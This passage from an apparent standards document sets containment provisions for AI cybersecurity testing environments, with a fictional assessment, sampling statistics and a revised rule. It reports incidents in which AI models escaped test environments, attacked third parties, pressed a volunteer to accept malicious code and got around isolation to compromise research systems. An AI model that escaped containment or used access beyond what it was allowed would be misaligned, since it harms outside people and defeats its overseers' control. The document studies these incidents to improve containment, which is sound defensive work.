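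The committee used "should" in TST-005 because some tests are meant to find out how a model behaves when nobody has spelled out the limits. The argument for "shall" is that the requirement is easy to follow and check, and that none of the prompts in the four incidents told Claude which systems were in scope. Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false. Even so, such an instruction is a weak safeguard. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

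### The assessment

The fictional company builds test environments and runs cybersecurity tests in them for AI developers, so it is both builder and tester. It has 2,400 environments in service, none of which needs internet access. In November 2026, an assessor begins judging the company against edition 1.0 of the provisions.

The assessor draws 59 environments at random and tries to reach outside systems from each. The committee chose 59 because, if none has a fault, the result supports a fault rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 environments. At 20 minutes each, 59 environments take about 20 hours and 300 would take 100.

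A clean sample of 59 would still be modest evidence, because a 5% failure rate would leave 120 of the 2,400 environments with the internet open. The real incidents were also far too rare for a sample of this size to detect reliably. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, so an assessor who picked 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one. The share of runs with an open connection was presumably higher, since a model doesn't always use one. The company therefore needs the check in TST-002 before every run, and the assessor uses the sample to judge whether the company's system of building and checking environments works.

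The random draw matters too, since 59 copies of one template would amount to little more than a single observation.

Fifty-eight environments are closed. From the last, number 0417, the assessor opens an ordinary public website. The logs explain how this happened:

- At 09:10 on Monday 9 November, the company tried to reach outside systems from 0417 and failed, as it should.
- At 11:30, an engineer opened a connection to install an update and forgot to close it.
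- At 15:00, the company started a run.
- On Tuesday, the assessor found the connection still open.

| Provision | Result | Verdict | Finding grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TST-001 | 58 environments closed, one open | Not met | Major |
| TST-002 | All 59 runs started after a failed attempt | Met | None |
| TST-003 | 20 of 20 staged contacts stopped, the slowest after 41 seconds | Met | None |
| TST-004 | No sign that any run reached an outside system | Not applicable | None |
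| TST-005 | 53 prompts have the instruction; the company recorded reasons for the other six | Followed | None |

The assessor writes: "TST-001, edition 1.0: on 10 November 2026, the assessor reached a public website from environment 0417, which the company uses for tests that do not need the internet."

The company objects to the grade, pointing out that 58 of 59 environments were closed and that the model in 0417 never used the connection. The committee has already settled the matter by making TST-001 essential, though under the usual definition of a major nonconformity the objection might have led to a long discussion. The real cases support the committee's choice, since three of the four Claude incidents involved only a single run. The fault also weakens the statistical evidence, because with one open environment in 59, the assessor can no longer rule out a fault rate of nearly 8%. Under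 a rule that allows no major nonconformities, the company doesn't get its certificate yet.

The company's incident records are empty, but that is not enough for a verdict on TST-004, because nobody knew of or suspected the January incident until August. The assessor therefore also reads the network logs for the 59 runs, including the one in 0417, and finds no outside contact.

### The correction

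The company closes the connection in environment 0417 the same afternoon. The assessor still needs to know whether the fault exists elsewhere and whether it has already hurt anyone. The company pauses its tests, checks all 2,400 environments with a script and finds three more open connections. Any outside contact would start the 72 hours under TST-004, so the company then searches the network logs of every run in those four environments and finds no such contact.

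The company traces the fault to its update procedure, which relied on engineers to remember to close connections. It changes the procedure so that connections close automatically after 30 minutes. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. AISI followed a similar order after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most testing.

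The assessor returns and draws 300 environments. A second sample of 59 would be too easy to pass by luck, because if 5% of the environments were still open, the company would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one clean result in two attempts. At that fault rate, a clean sample of 300 would be almost impossible. All 300 are closed, which supports a fault rate below 1%. The assessor closes the finding, and the final report includes both samples.

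### Revising TST-002

The assessment also exposed a fault in the standard. TST-002 requires an attempt before the run but doesn't limit how long before, so the company met it despite starting a run with the internet open. The gap was almost six hours, but the assessor couldn't record a nonconformity for it without adding a time limit to the text.

The committee replaces the provision in edition 1.1:

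- **TST-002:** Withdrawn on 1 March 2027. Replaced by TST-006.
- **TST-006:** Where a test does not need the internet, the tester shall start each run no more than ten minutes after an attempt to reach outside systems from the test environment has failed.

The responsible party, verb, weight and evidence stay the same. The acceptance criterion now requires the log to show a failed attempt in the ten minutes before each run the assessor examines.

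The provision needs a new code because Monday's log for 0417 passes the old text and fails the new one. The November verdict and any contract that cites "TST-002, edition 1.0" still refer to the old text. The withdrawal notice points to the replacement, but a customer with such a contract has to amend it to get the stricter check.

An engineer could still open a connection during the ten minutes or after the run has started. TST-003 covers that case, but only if the monitor works.

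### What the five provisions leave out

All five provisions concern the environment and the people who run it, so a company could meet them all even if its model readily attacks third parties. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour, but they show how much preventing harm depends on containment.

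The largest gap is harm through a connection that the tester has allowed. In AISI's tests, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get a volunteer to accept malicious code. TST-001 and TST-006 wouldn't have applied, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. TST-003 might not have helped either, because much of the activity took place on GitHub, a software-sharing site that a tester might well put on the list. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

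The committee could add a provision that the tester shall allow a model to download from listed sites but not to post or upload anything. An assessor could check this easily, and it would have blocked much of what happened. It wouldn't suit tests in which the model has to send data, where someone would still have to judge which messages could hurt a stranger.

The provisions also don't show that a closed environment will stay closed against a capable model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised both its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessor who tried ordinary connections might have found nothing wrong with those environments. Even 300 clean results show only that nobody has left a connection open, and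 are little evidence of whether a model could make one.

Anthropic recommends having the model itself try to escape before the tests begin, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. The committee could turn this into a requirement that fixes the number of attempts and hours. A pass would apply only to that model, and the tester would have to repeat the exercise before putting a more capable model in the same environment.
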